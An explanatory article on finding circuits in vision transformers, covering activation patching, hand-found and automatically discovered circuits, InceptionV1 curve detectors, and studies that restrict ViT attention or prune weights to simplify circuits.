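# Handcrafted and automatically discovered circuits in vision transformers

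## Vision transformers, circuits and the two ways to find them

A vision transformer, or ViT, is a neural network that cuts an image into patches and processes them as a sequence of vectors, much as a language model processes words. A circuit is a subset of the network's components or connections that researchers claim accounts for one behaviour, such as recognising zebras. The search for circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain how a trained network produces its outputs by studying its internals. This work began with convolutional networks, an older family of vision models, then moved largely to language models, and has only recently returned to images with ViTs. Researchers can find a circuit by hand, inspecting the network and intervening on one part at a time, or use an algorithm to select it.

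### One image through a ViT-B/32

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the ViT, with as few changes to the language transformer as possible. A model's name gives its size and the width of its patches, so ViT-B/32 is the "Base" size with patches of 32 by 32 pixels. It divides a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph of a zebra into a seven-by-seven grid of 49 patches. The number of patches is N = HW/P², where H and W are the height and width of the image and P is the width of a patch. Each patch holds 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values, which a learned matrix maps to a vector of 768 numbers. The model puts a CLS (for "class") token in front of these 49 vectors, making 50 tokens. The CLS token doesn't represent any part of the image and starts out the same for every photograph. Each token also receives a learned position vector, because attention alone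 doesn't account for where a patch lies.

The tokens then pass through 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small network of two layers). Only the heads move information between tokens. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) splits each head into a query-key part, which sets how strongly each token attends to each other token, and an output-value part, which sets what information the head copies between them. With 50 tokens, each head's attention pattern is a 50 × 50 table of weights. In the zebra photograph, a late head might put most of the CLS token's attention on the patches of striped flank and copy information from those patches into the CLS token. The MLP processes each token separately, expanding its 768 numbers to 3,072 neurons and compressing them back to 768.

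Heads and MLPs do not overwrite the vectors they read. They add to them. If z is the set of token vectors entering a layer and LN is a normalisation step that rescales each vector, the layer computes

$$z' = z + \text{Attention}(\text{LN}(z)), \qquad z_{\text{next}} = z' + \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(z')).$$

The running sum is called the residual stream. Layers only add to it, so the MLP in layer 9 can read what a head in layer 2 wrote, even if no layer in between uses it. After the last layer, a classifier reads only the CLS token and produces a score, called a logit, for each class. A model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, has 1,000 classes. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, has no fixed list of classes. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) defines the logit of a class in CLIP as the dot product of the image's vector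 with the vector of a text naming the class.

### Nodes, edges and circuits

Since every component reads from and adds to one shared sum, researchers can draw the whole model as a graph in which each node is a component and each edge carries one node's output to another. A ViT-B has 156 components if each head and MLP counts as one. With the input and the logits added as nodes, and an edge from each node to every later one that can read it, the graph has 11,611 edges. Żukowska and colleagues define a circuit as a subset of these edges. They call it faithful if the model, restricted to that subset, loses no more than a small chosen amount of performance.

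There is less agreement about what it means to call part of a model a circuit. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit research, describes a circuit as the small mechanism that the model actually uses. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) define it operationally as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance, and they accept that the result depends on how one draws the graph and picks the edges. One behaviour can have several acceptable circuits under this operational definition, while the stronger definition implies that there should be a single correct one.

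An invented toy model shows how much depends on how the graph is drawn. Its first layer has heads A and B and an MLP, M1, and its second has heads C and D and an MLP, M2. Counted as above, it has 26 edges, and so about 67 million possible subsets of edges. Suppose that, to recognise zebras, head A combines light and dark from neighbouring patches, M1 turns the alternation into a signal for stripes, and head C carries that signal to the CLS token.

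- With heads and MLPs as nodes, the circuit is input → A → M1 → C → logits, five nodes and four edges.
- With neurons as nodes, M1 comes apart. Say it has four neurons, that stripes raise neurons 1 and 2, and that the bars of a fence raise neurons 2 and 3. The zebra circuit now contains neurons 1 and 2, and neuron 2 is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to unrelated things.
- With features as nodes, the unit is a direction across neurons, which an auxiliary network called a sparse autoencoder can learn. "Neurons 1 and 2 together" becomes a single node, stripes, and the fence has a node of its own.

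All three descriptions fit the same weights, but their lists of internal nodes have no entry in common, and heads A and C may appear in the neuron and feature versions only as lines between nodes. On real ViTs, the choice of unit also affects how well a circuit preserves the model's behaviour. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found that circuits of features preserved much more of the models' behaviour than circuits of neurons. Units can also be smaller than a head. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026), a study of small attention-only transformers, recovered structure inside the weights of single heads that no method with whole heads as its units could have shown.

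### Clean images, corrupted images and patching

To learn whether a component matters, an experimenter has to change it and watch the model's output. The bluntest way is ablation, which removes the component's contribution. Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zeros, mean ablation replaces it with its average over a dataset, and resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on another input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out a weakness of zero ablation, which is that it affects the model if the component is relevant to any property of the input. A head that detects grass or daylight could therefore look like part of the zebra circuit.

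Activation patching controls for this with a pair of inputs. The clean image contains the evidence for the behaviour, and the corrupted image is ideally identical except that the evidence is gone. For the zebra, Żukowska and colleagues use software to cut the animal out of the photograph and an inpainting model to fill the hole with plausible background. A grey rectangle would also remove the zebra, but the model was never trained on pictures like that. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), by Zhang and Nanda, recommends corrupted inputs that resemble ordinary ones for much the same reason.

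The experiment takes three runs. In the first two, the experimenter runs the model on the clean image and then on the corrupted one, storing the outputs of all components. In the third run, the experimenter feeds in one of the images, replaces the output of a chosen component with the value stored from the other, and lets the rest of the computation proceed. The usual measure of the effect is the logit difference, the logit of the right class minus that of a chosen wrong one. The numbers below are invented, with gazelle as the wrong class.

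| Run | Zebra logit | Gazelle logit | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| Corrupted image | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| Corrupted image, head C's output from the clean run | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Clean image, head C's output from the corrupted run | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Corrupted image, head D's output from the clean run | 3 | −1 | 4 |

The gap between the clean and corrupted runs is 10. Restoring head C in the corrupted run closes 6 of it, or 60%. This is called denoising, and it tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising corrupts head C in the clean run to test whether the component is necessary, and here it causes a drop of only 3 out of the 10. The two figures can differ because another head may carry some of the same evidence, which lets the model produce the behaviour without C. The opposite pattern occurs when the behaviour requires two components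 together. Restoring only one then does nothing, while corrupting either one breaks the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore treat denoising and noising as different experiments.

In the last row, head D also moves the logit difference to 4, but only because the gazelle logit fell sharply. The zebra logit has not changed. The logit difference alone doesn't show this, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise looking at the separate logits. They still prefer the logit difference to the probability of the right answer. Components add to the residual stream, and their additions carry over almost linearly to the logits, whereas adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. With 1,000 classes, the choice of gazelle is also a little arbitrary. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* avoids that choice by subtracting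 the average logit over all classes.

Patching works on edges too. The experimenter then changes what one receiver reads from a sender and leaves the sender's output intact for every other reader. To test a whole candidate circuit, Żukowska and colleagues give each node v the input

$$\text{in}_v = \sum_{u} \big( i_{uv}\, r_u(x) + (1 - i_{uv})\, r_u(\tilde{x}) \big),$$

where $r_u(x)$ is what node u adds to the residual stream on the clean image, $r_u(\tilde{x})$ is what it adds on the corrupted one, and $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge from u to v belongs to the circuit and 0 if it does not. Zebra evidence can then travel only along the circuit's own edges.

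Every result of this kind depends on the pair of images. If the corrupted image showed a horse on the same grass, patching would find components that distinguish a zebra from a horse, but not those that respond to any large animal.

### Handcrafted and automatic circuits

"Handcrafted" has two senses, which call for different evidence. In one sense, it describes a circuit that researchers find by hand in a trained model. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe the usual procedure, in which researchers choose a behaviour and a dataset, decide what counts as a node, locate the relevant components by patching, interpret what each one does, and test the result, repeating steps as needed. Joseph's *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* reports that patching a single head in a ViT (layer 11, head 4) could flip the model's answer from tabby cat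 to Border collie. The attention pattern showed that this head collects information about cats' ears and faces into the CLS token. This explains only one node, and Joseph lists the full circuit for cats and dogs as an open problem.

People set the weights of a hand-written circuit themselves, so there is nothing to discover. Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues presented in 2023, compiles a human-readable program into a transformer's weights. Because the right answer is known in advance, anyone can check a discovery method against it. Trained models have no known right answer, and *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) notes that hand-found circuits often serve as an imperfect reference standard instead. Published work on vision transformers appears to contain hand-found circuits and parts of circuits, but almost no hand-written ones.

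In automatic circuit discovery, an algorithm selects the circuit. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), by Conmy and colleagues, introduced ACDC, a method modelled on how researchers work by hand. It patches each edge of the graph in turn and discards those whose removal barely changes the output. Methods that need less compute estimate the effects of all edges at once from gradients. Others avoid running the model on particular images as far as possible. For example, *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) derives graphs of concepts in ViTs directly from learned parameters. A search like ACDC produces a list of edges and a score. Researchers either skip explaining what a component is for or do it afterwards.

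Few methods are fully automatic. Żukowska and colleagues, who applied the ACDC approach to ViTs, picked the classes, used 128 images for each, and set a pruning threshold for each class so that the circuit kept more than 80% of the model's performance. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, combine manual and automatic work more thoroughly. They began with the hypothesis that ViTs recognise abstract ideas such as anger through concrete things such as fire, and collected icons to test it. An algorithm traced the features, a language model labelled what the icons contained, and human annotators checked the labels. Identifying which choices people made describes a circuit more accurately than calling it either handcrafted or automatically discovered.

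No published study seems to compare a complete circuit built by people with a complete one selected by an algorithm for the same vision transformer and behaviour, so it is unclear whether the two would describe the same computation. A partial comparison exists for language models. Wang and colleagues found by hand a circuit in GPT-2 small that completes "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". When Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on that task, every head it recovered was one that Wang's group had already identified. This is encouraging, but it shows only that the methods agree on those heads, not on what the heads do, and ACDC may have missed parts of the circuit that Wang's group found. A mismatch would not prove that the two methods had described different mechanisms, either. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five language models and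 found that circuits with different edges could carry out the same computation.

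## What gets harder between convolutional networks and transformers

The best-known circuit worked out by hand in a vision model is in InceptionV1, a convolutional network that sorts ImageNet photographs into categories. A group centred on OpenAI explained part of the network in the Circuits thread, a series of articles that the online journal Distill began publishing in March 2020. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) opened the series with *Zoom In*, which made three claims they called speculative: networks contain features that people can understand, the weights between those features form circuits that people can also understand, and similar features and circuits form in different models. A family of ten neurons that respond to curves became the main test of the first two claims.

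### Ten neurons that respond to curves

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, over its input and applies the same weights at every position. The Circuits articles call a detector applied this way a "neuron", so a neuron's output is a map of where its pattern occurs. The curve detectors, in a layer called 3b, respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, and each one responds most strongly to a different orientation. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) chose them in *Curve Detectors* because artificial curves are easy to draw, and because so few layers separate these neurons from the pixels that a person can trace every chain of neurons back to the input.

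Before tracing anything, the group had to establish that the neurons respond to curves. Much of the work concerned a single neuron, 3b:379, which is active in only 11% of cases. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing how strongly the neuron responded to each, into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and images with no curve. Strong responses reliably came from curves. Weak responses were far more common, and many came from images he had labelled as having no curve. When the group weighted responses by their size, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's output. The group attributed much of the rest to labelling errors, because tracing a response back to the previous layer often revealed a faint curve that Cammarata had missed. That explanation is plausible, but it uses the neuron's own behaviour to correct the labels that were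 meant to test it.

Drawn curves gave a cleaner test because the group could set their orientation and radius exactly. The best of them raised a neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its ImageNet average. Each neuron responded most strongly at its preferred orientation, and as the curve turned away from it, that neuron's response faded and the next one's grew. Two straight lines meeting at an angle produced a weaker response, which strengthened as the group rounded the corner. But barely visible changes to a curve could shift the response by several standard deviations, and the ten preferred orientations left gaps, which neurons tuned to two orientations at once help to fill. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find more curve detectors in the same network, so even here single neurons were not quite the right unit of analysis.

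### Reading a kernel

To explain how the ten neurons work, the researchers read the weights that feed them. Each neuron in InceptionV1 is a linear combination of neurons in the previous layer, followed by a step that turns negative values into zero. If $x_c(q)$ is the output of an earlier neuron c at position q, then the later neuron's value at position p, before that step, is

$$y(p) = b + \sum_{c} \sum_{\delta} W_{c,\delta}\, x_c(p+\delta),$$

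where b is a constant and δ runs over the positions in the kernel. The curve detectors have kernels of five by five, so 25 fixed numbers describe the whole direct effect of one earlier neuron on one later neuron.

Those numbers mean little until someone knows what the earlier neuron responds to. The layer before 3b, called 3a, contains simpler curve detectors and line detectors. Suppose that an early neuron and a later one both respond to arches. For pairs like this, Olah and colleagues found strong positive weights in the shape of the curve itself, with small negative weights or zeros around them. An invented kernel of this kind might be

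$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 2 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & -1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & -1 & -1 & -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A large arch activates the early neuron at the five positions with positive weights, which gives 1 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 6. If the arch lies one row lower, the same five activations are multiplied by the weights 0, −1, 0, 0 and 0, which gives −1. A texture made of small arches activates the early neuron at all 25 positions but gives only 2, because the negative weights offset most of the positive ones. A person can therefore describe the kernel as a simple rule that the curve detector responds where short pieces of curve line up along a longer one. Kernels from early neurons with the opposite orientation are negative all along the curve. If another curve detector prefers a curve rotated by some angle, its pattern of weights is rotated by the same angle.

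Circuits closer to the pixels can be read in the same way. The first layer contains Gabor filters, which respond to an edge at a particular angle and position. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* explains that the next layer adds up Gabor filters of similar orientation, including pairs with light and dark swapped, to make detectors that tolerate small shifts and respond whichever side of the edge is dark. Rohin Shah, who summarised the series for the Alignment Newsletter, says that Gabor filters build rough lines, rough lines build lines and early curves, and those build the full curves. Many neurons along the way are rotated copies of one another, so understanding one is enough to understand the others, which Shah estimates cuts the work about fiftyfold. Olah and colleagues saw no sign of a second mechanism that activates the curve detectors, but they report many smaller weights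 whose role they do not understand.

### A copy with hand-written weights

If this account of the hand-found circuit is right, someone who knows it should be able to write the weights of a curve detector from scratch. Olah did so, which provides a check on the account, and Cammarata extended the result. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) describes a small Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers. The copy has around 50,000 parameters, and according to Shah, its author set them without looking at the original network.

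*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compared the natural and artificial neurons by showing both sets the same synthetic curves and measuring how strongly they responded. Across a range of radii and orientations, the artificial neurons approximated the natural ones. Shah notes that the copy was less robust to colours and textures. *Curve Detectors* had shown that the natural neurons respond to curves largely regardless of colour, brightness and texture, so the hand-written weights reproduce how the network assembles a curve but miss part of what makes the detectors work on photographs. Two networks can also respond similarly without computing their responses in the same way. The evidence that these two share a method comes from the original network's kernels, where the researchers could see short curves arranged along a longer one, as they are in the copy.

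All this took far longer than the group expected. They first allowed a week for the curve family but spent months on it. In the same 2020 talk, Olah estimated that the group understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, with about 80% coverage in the early layers. He also said that nobody understood any non-trivial network completely. A ViT therefore has to be compared with a convolutional network that people had only partly explained, mostly in its early layers.

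### Attention in place of kernels

A curve with a radius of 60 pixels does not fit inside one patch of a ViT-B/32, since even a quarter of the circle is 60 pixels wide. To assemble such a curve, the model has to combine patches through attention. For one head, the counterpart of the kernel equation is

$$y_i = \sum_{j} A_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(s_{ik})}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{x_i W_{QK}\, x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

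Here $x_j$ is the normalised vector of token j, $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ are the head's query-key and output-value matrices, and d is a constant, 64 in a ViT-B. Both matrices stay fixed after training. Like a kernel's weight, the attention weight $A_{ij}$ sets how much position j contributes to position i, but it changes with every image.

The attention weight between two patches can change even when neither patch does. Suppose a head gives every striped patch a score $s$ of 3 and every other token a score of 0. If one of the 50 tokens is striped, it receives an attention weight of 0.29. If nine other patches also become striped, each of the ten receives 0.08, because the weights must add up to 1. The first patch's weight falls by more than two-thirds, although its pixels haven't changed. A convolutional kernel would use the same weight in both images.

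There are also many more attention weights to examine. ViT-B and GPT-2 small, the language model in which Wang's group found their circuit by hand, both have 144 heads. The table shows how many attention weights each model produces for a single input, which for GPT-2 is the sentence about John and Mary.

| Model and input | Tokens | Weights per head | Weights over 144 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, one sentence | 15 | 120 | 17,280 |
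| ViT-B/32, one image | 50 | 2,500 | 360,000 |
| ViT-B/16, one image | 197 | 38,809 | 5,588,496 |

At one attention weight per second, a person would need 100 hours to read all the weights for a single image in a ViT-B/32 and about 1,550 hours in a ViT-B/16. Many of these weights have little or no effect. In the last layer, for example, the classifier uses only the CLS token, so only one row of 50 weights in each ViT-B/32 head's table can influence the answer. Even so, there are too many weights for inspecting them one by one to be practical. Joseph's software draws a head's table as an interactive picture. This worked for a model with 32-pixel patches, but Joseph found the tables for 16-pixel patches too large to display easily.

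Researchers can still read the fixed matrices, but $W_{QK}$ gives them only the rule that produces the attention weights, and interpreting it requires knowing what the token vectors contain. Some heads are more like kernels than others. Joseph found that attention in the first layer is strongly geometric, with one head that specialises in the corners of the image. This is simpler than attention that depends on what the image shows, but it still differs from a kernel, which does the same thing everywhere. A ViT's learned position vectors allow a head to treat a corner differently from the centre, so a researcher who has explained a head at one position has to check whether the explanation holds at the others.

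### Links between distant layers

The curve detectors in 3b depend directly only on layer 3a, so *Curve Detectors* could account exactly for what raised or lowered their response to any image by multiplying each activation in 3a by the corresponding weight. This revealed the faint curves that Cammarata had overlooked.

In a ViT-B, a head in layer 12 reads the sum of the embedded image and the outputs of 143 earlier heads and MLPs. Even if each layer counts as a single step, a signal from layer 2 can reach layer 9 through any combination of the six layers between them, which gives 64 routes, compared with one in a network that connects only adjacent layers. The model does not store the strength of a direct link as a weight, so a researcher has to multiply the matrix that one component uses to write to the residual stream by the matrix that another uses to read from it. The normalisation step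 between them also rescales the signal by an amount that depends on everything else in the stream.

The residual stream does make one measurement easier. Because the final CLS vector is a sum, researchers can calculate how much each head and MLP adds directly to the logit of a class. Joseph used this method, called direct logit attribution, to show that a ViT begins to separate a tabby cat and a collie from a banana at the eighth layer. An early neuron in InceptionV1 has no such direct contribution, because everything it computes passes through later layers. But direct logit attribution misses indirect effects. An early head may add nothing directly to the zebra logit and still be essential because a later MLP uses its output. Researchers need patching to find such a link.

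### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Interpreting a weight requires knowing what the neurons at both ends respond to, but InceptionV1 already had neurons that respond to more than one kind of thing. One responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A strong weight from this neuron could belong to a circuit for cats, a circuit for cars or both. Olah and colleagues called such polysemantic neurons a major challenge for their programme.

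ViT neurons have a reputation for being more polysemantic than those in convolutional networks, but the evidence for a difference is thin. In *Sparse but not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) describes the internal features of ViTs trained on labelled images as highly polysemantic and attributes this to training that mainly rewards telling classes apart. InceptionV1 was also trained to classify images, so this kind of training cannot explain why a ViT would be harder to interpret. Zhang also found that neurons respond to many ImageNet classes, but compared one ViT only with pruned versions of itself, not with a convolutional network.

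Researchers have also found curve detectors in ViTs, so ViTs still have at least some of the simple features that made InceptionV1 approachable. ViTs may seem harder to understand partly because researchers have studied the two kinds of network at different depths. In InceptionV1, Olah's group understood most of the neurons near the input, where the curve detectors are. Work on ViTs often starts from the predicted class, which depends on all 12 layers, and nobody had explained InceptionV1 from pixels to class either.

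A better-founded difference is in what counts as a unit. InceptionV1 applies ReLU to each neuron separately, which gives the network some reason to use single neurons for single features. A ViT also applies a nonlinearity to each of its MLP neurons, but not to the 768 dimensions of the residual stream. A feature can lie along any direction in that space, and someone who inspects the dimensions one at a time may never see it.

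### Two-way attention and the missing vocabulary

Two further difficulties on Joseph's list distinguish ViTs from language models more than from convolutional networks. They matter because most methods researchers now apply to ViTs come from work on language.

In a typical language transformer, a word can attend only to itself and earlier words, so information moves in one direction along the sentence and a researcher can rule out almost half of the possible links in advance. A ViT has no such restriction, and Joseph notes that it can be unclear which way information flows. Induction heads in language models find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. They have no obvious equivalent in an image, because no patch comes before another.

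A transformer's layers still run in order, so a researcher always knows which computation came first, but it is hard to know what a token stands for. In the zebra photograph, the token for a patch of flank might collect information from the surrounding patches in layer 3 and pass the combined result back to them in layer 4. By the last layers, its vector could hold information about the whole animal or about the background. A convolutional layer also combines information from all sides, but a five-by-five kernel limits how far that information can travel in one step, whereas attention can move it across the whole image.

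Joseph found that patch tokens in a ViT trained on ImageNet nevertheless keep much of their local meaning. Using a picture of a cat sitting in a toilet, Joseph applied the classifier to every patch token of the last layer instead of to the CLS token. The classifier labeled the patches showing the cat "cat" and those showing the toilet "toilet", although nobody had trained the model to locate objects. Joseph also reports that patches in the upper layers of CLIP store global information and lists the reason as an open problem.

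A language model has a fixed list of perhaps 50,000 tokens, and researchers can compare an internal vector with that list to see which word it resembles. ViTs have no such vocabulary, so it is harder to name what a vector represents. Joseph gives the example of a yellow patch on a goldfinch, which might represent "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch", "bird" or "animal". ImageNet's 1,000 classes can serve as a makeshift vocabulary, but they sometimes produce odd labels, such as "bagel" for the centre of a green apple and "abaya", a robe worn by women in parts of the Muslim world, for some children. Many things that a patch may show have no matching class, so researchers can't tell from a wrong label whether the model has misread the patch or merely lacks the name.

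InceptionV1's internal features had no existing names either. For each neuron, Olah's group generated an image that activated it as strongly as possible and used that image as its label. This works well when a neuron responds to one thing. In a residual stream, researchers first have to find the directions worth naming.

### Smaller models

Some of these difficulties may matter less because image models are small. A commenter on Joseph's post argued that an image model needs far fewer parameters than a comparably impressive language model, so there is less to interpret. The commenter mainly meant models that generate or compress images, such as Stable Diffusion, but a ViT-B is small too, with about 7.1 million weights in each layer and 85 million across all 12. GPT-2 small has layers of the same dimensions, and researchers have found a circuit in it by hand, so the number of weights alone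 can't explain the lack of complete circuits for ViTs. But a ViT-B is about 1,700 times as large as the curve circuit.

Another of the commenter's arguments does not carry over to classifiers. When a model compresses and restores an image, the ideal output is the input itself, so researchers can measure every error exactly. They can't do this for a classifier, because nobody knows what the ideal 1,000 logits for a photograph of a zebra, for example, would be.

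The commenter also suggested that the missing vocabulary could be useful. People who study language models tend to pick a concept that already has a name and look for its circuit, so they may overlook concepts that the model uses but people have never named. With images, they would have to deal with such concepts from the start. The commenter called this a hunch, and no experiment in the discussion supports it. Researchers who want something simpler can use the nine tiny ViTs that Joseph's group released, most of which have one to four layers, though an explanation of such a model may not hold for a ViT-B.

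### Training a model to communicate less

Murphy (2026), in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, kept the depth of an ordinary ViT but penalized communication between patches during training. The experiments used ViT-Tiny, which has 12 layers with three heads each, and ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Murphy put a bottleneck after each of the 36 heads. A small network converts the head's output for a patch into a probability distribution, the model draws a random sample from it, and a second small network turns the sample into the update that is added to the residual stream. If the distribution is the same for every patch, the sample carries no information about the image.

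Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + \beta \sum_{\ell,i} D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z \mid \Delta_i^{\ell})\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}$ is the ordinary classification error, $\Delta_i^{\ell}$ is the attention output for patch i in layer ℓ, and z is the sample. The last term, summed over the heads as well, measures how far each distribution departs from a fixed standard one. It gives an upper limit on the information that the heads send, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), and β sets the price per nat. Murphy also replaced the CLS token with an average over all patches, so that the model could still classify an image when no information passed between patches at all.

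With no attention, the model reached 69.2% accuracy, against 78.2% for an unmodified ViT, so all communication between patches added nine percentage points on this dataset. About one nat for every ten patches raised accuracy by one or two points, and about one nat per patch raised it by roughly two more. At the high penalty of β = 10, only one of the 36 heads sent a noticeable amount of information. Four heads did so at β = 4, 14 at β = 1 and all 36 at β = 0.01.

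The one head that remained active at β = 10 seemed to mark patches that were part of a repeated pattern. Murphy tested this by choosing a random patch in each of 1,024 images and pasting copies of it elsewhere in the same image. Although the patch itself did not change, the head's message about it shifted further as the number of copies rose from 4 to 16 to 64. One head in the β = 4 model behaved the same way, but another in that model showed no systematic change, so the effect was not just every head reacting to a damaged image. Murphy trained the β = 10 model from three random starting points, and each time a head appeared to respond to repetition.

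This test resembles the tests with drawn curves. It starts with a specific hypothesis about one component, changes the image in a controlled way and includes a component that should not respond. It covers much less, however, because Murphy explains what the head responds to but not how earlier layers produce the information it uses. The head also belongs to a model in which attention does very little. As the penalty β falls and accuracy rises, more heads become active and their roles diversify. Murphy found few strong similarities between the four active heads at β = 4 and the 14 at β = 1, so we can learn little about a model closer to an ordinary ViT by explaining the restricted one. The method also requires a new training run for each value of β and can't simplify a model that is already trained.

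### Removing weights after training

Zhang tested a different restriction, sparse weights, on a larger model. Gao and colleagues had found that language transformers have compact circuits if training forces most of their weights to zero. Zhang instead took an already trained ViT, DeiT-III B/16, and removed up to 90% of its weights, choosing those with the smallest product of weight and typical input. Two more passes through the training data recovered much of the lost accuracy. With 70% of its weights removed, the model classified 80.4% of ImageNet images correctly, down from 83.7%.

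For each of 100 classes, an algorithm then searched both the full model and the one with 70% of its weights removed for a small set of nodes that could recognise the class while every other node stayed at its average value.

| | Full model | 70% of weights removed |
|---|---|---|
| Connections in the circuit | 32.4% | 12.9% |
| Nodes in the circuit | 29.0% | 41.6% |
| Accuracy of the circuit | 89.1% | 89.6% |

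The circuits in the pruned model had 2.5 times fewer connections, but they needed a larger share of the nodes. Zhang cautions that the drop in connections partly reflects how few there were to choose from. Judging by the figures, this may explain almost all of the drop. If both percentages refer to the connections of the full model, which fits the pattern across all the pruning levels, the pruned model kept only 30% of the connections and its circuits used 43% of those. The full model's circuits used 32% of its connections, so by this measure pruning made the circuits less selective.

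Pruning also did not make the models' parts easier to understand. Neurons responded to about as many classes as before, and sparse autoencoder features were not consistently more specific. Zhang points out that a model trained with few weights from the start might behave differently, as Gao and colleagues' language models did.

Murphy's more encouraging result could therefore come from restricting the model during training, restricting communication instead of weights, or using a much smaller model and an easier dataset. The two studies also measured different things. Zhang extracted circuits without working out what any of them computes, and Murphy worked out only what single heads respond to.

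## Building a circuit by hand in a vision transformer

A finished hand-built circuit consists of components, the links between them and an account of what each component does. For example, the circuit that Wang's group found in GPT-2 small has 26 attention heads, which Bayat Makou and colleagues describe as falling into seven classes. The usual procedure for building one comes from work on language models, and several groups have carried out parts of it on ViTs.

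### Choosing a behaviour and making image pairs

The model has to perform the behaviour reliably. If it recognises the zebra in only half of the test photographs, an average over all of them mixes images on which the mechanism worked with images on which it failed, and an essential component can look unimportant. Researchers can avoid this by measuring accuracy first. A behaviour such as "recognising animals" can also be too broad. It might depend on stripes in one photograph and feathers in another, so patching will identify different components for different images. A deeper problem, which accuracy can't reveal, is that people chose the behaviour and the model may not divide up its work in the same way. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that this has led some researchers to question whether it makes sense to pick a task first and then look for its circuit.

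Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, studied a narrow behaviour, judging whether two objects are the same. Each image shows two simple objects, each with one of 16 shapes and one of 16 colours, and the right answer is "same" only if both shape and colour match. The group took pretrained ViTs, mainly CLIP, and trained them further on 6,400 of these images. CLIP and DINOv2, a ViT that learns from images without labels, then answered at least 97% of new test images correctly. A harder version shows two pairs of objects. The model has to judge each pair and then answer "same" if the two judgements agree, even if both are "different".

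Drawn images also make it easy to produce good pairs, because changing one object from red to blue can change the right answer while leaving the rest of the picture unchanged. However, the findings may apply only to simple shapes and to a model with extra training on them. Lepori and colleagues did see a similar pattern of processing in more realistic computer-generated scenes.

A bad pair of photographs can distort the results in two ways. If the clean and corrupted images produce nearly the same logit difference, small fluctuations look like large percentage effects. With a gap of only 0.5, a random change of 0.2 looks like a 40% effect. And if the editing leaves traces, components that respond to those traces will look like part of the circuit. A researcher can check for this by editing something irrelevant in the same way, such as removing a bush instead of the zebra. A component that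 reacts just as strongly to the missing bush is probably responding to the editing.

### Choosing the units

The researcher then decides whether to use whole heads and MLPs, individual neurons, or learned features as nodes, and whether to count each head once or once per token. A ViT-B/32 has 144 heads but 7,200 head-token pairs. Treating each head as one node keeps the list short but doesn't show where in the image the head matters. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite research reporting that, in language models, methods that ignore position miss important parts of circuits and include unimportant ones.

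The same animal can appear anywhere in an image, so the 17th patch has no fixed meaning. Lepori and colleagues placed every object inside one 32-pixel patch, or inside a block of four smaller patches, so they always knew which tokens stood for which object. In a photograph, though, a zebra covers an irregular group of patches, some of which also contain grass. Joseph describes masks that mark each object in ImageNet photographs, which would let a researcher group tokens by the object they show.

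Units that are too coarse tend to affect unrelated behaviours, and their function is hard to summarise. If the units are too fine, the effect spreads over hundreds of nodes, none of which matters much alone. In either case, the researcher has to choose the units again.

### Locating candidates

Direct logit attribution is a practical first step because it needs only one run per image. In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) used the same idea to decide which parts of three CLIP models to study. They replaced the MLPs' direct contribution to the final image vector with its average over many images. This lowered ViT-L/14's ImageNet accuracy only from 75.3% to 74.1%, and the other two models lost 1.7 and 3.2 percentage points. Doing the same to all but the last four attention layers also made little difference, but accuracy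 fell drastically once they included those four. They therefore studied only the 64 heads in the last four layers of ViT-L/14.

The MLPs and early heads may still matter indirectly, because the experiment left what they send to the late heads unchanged.

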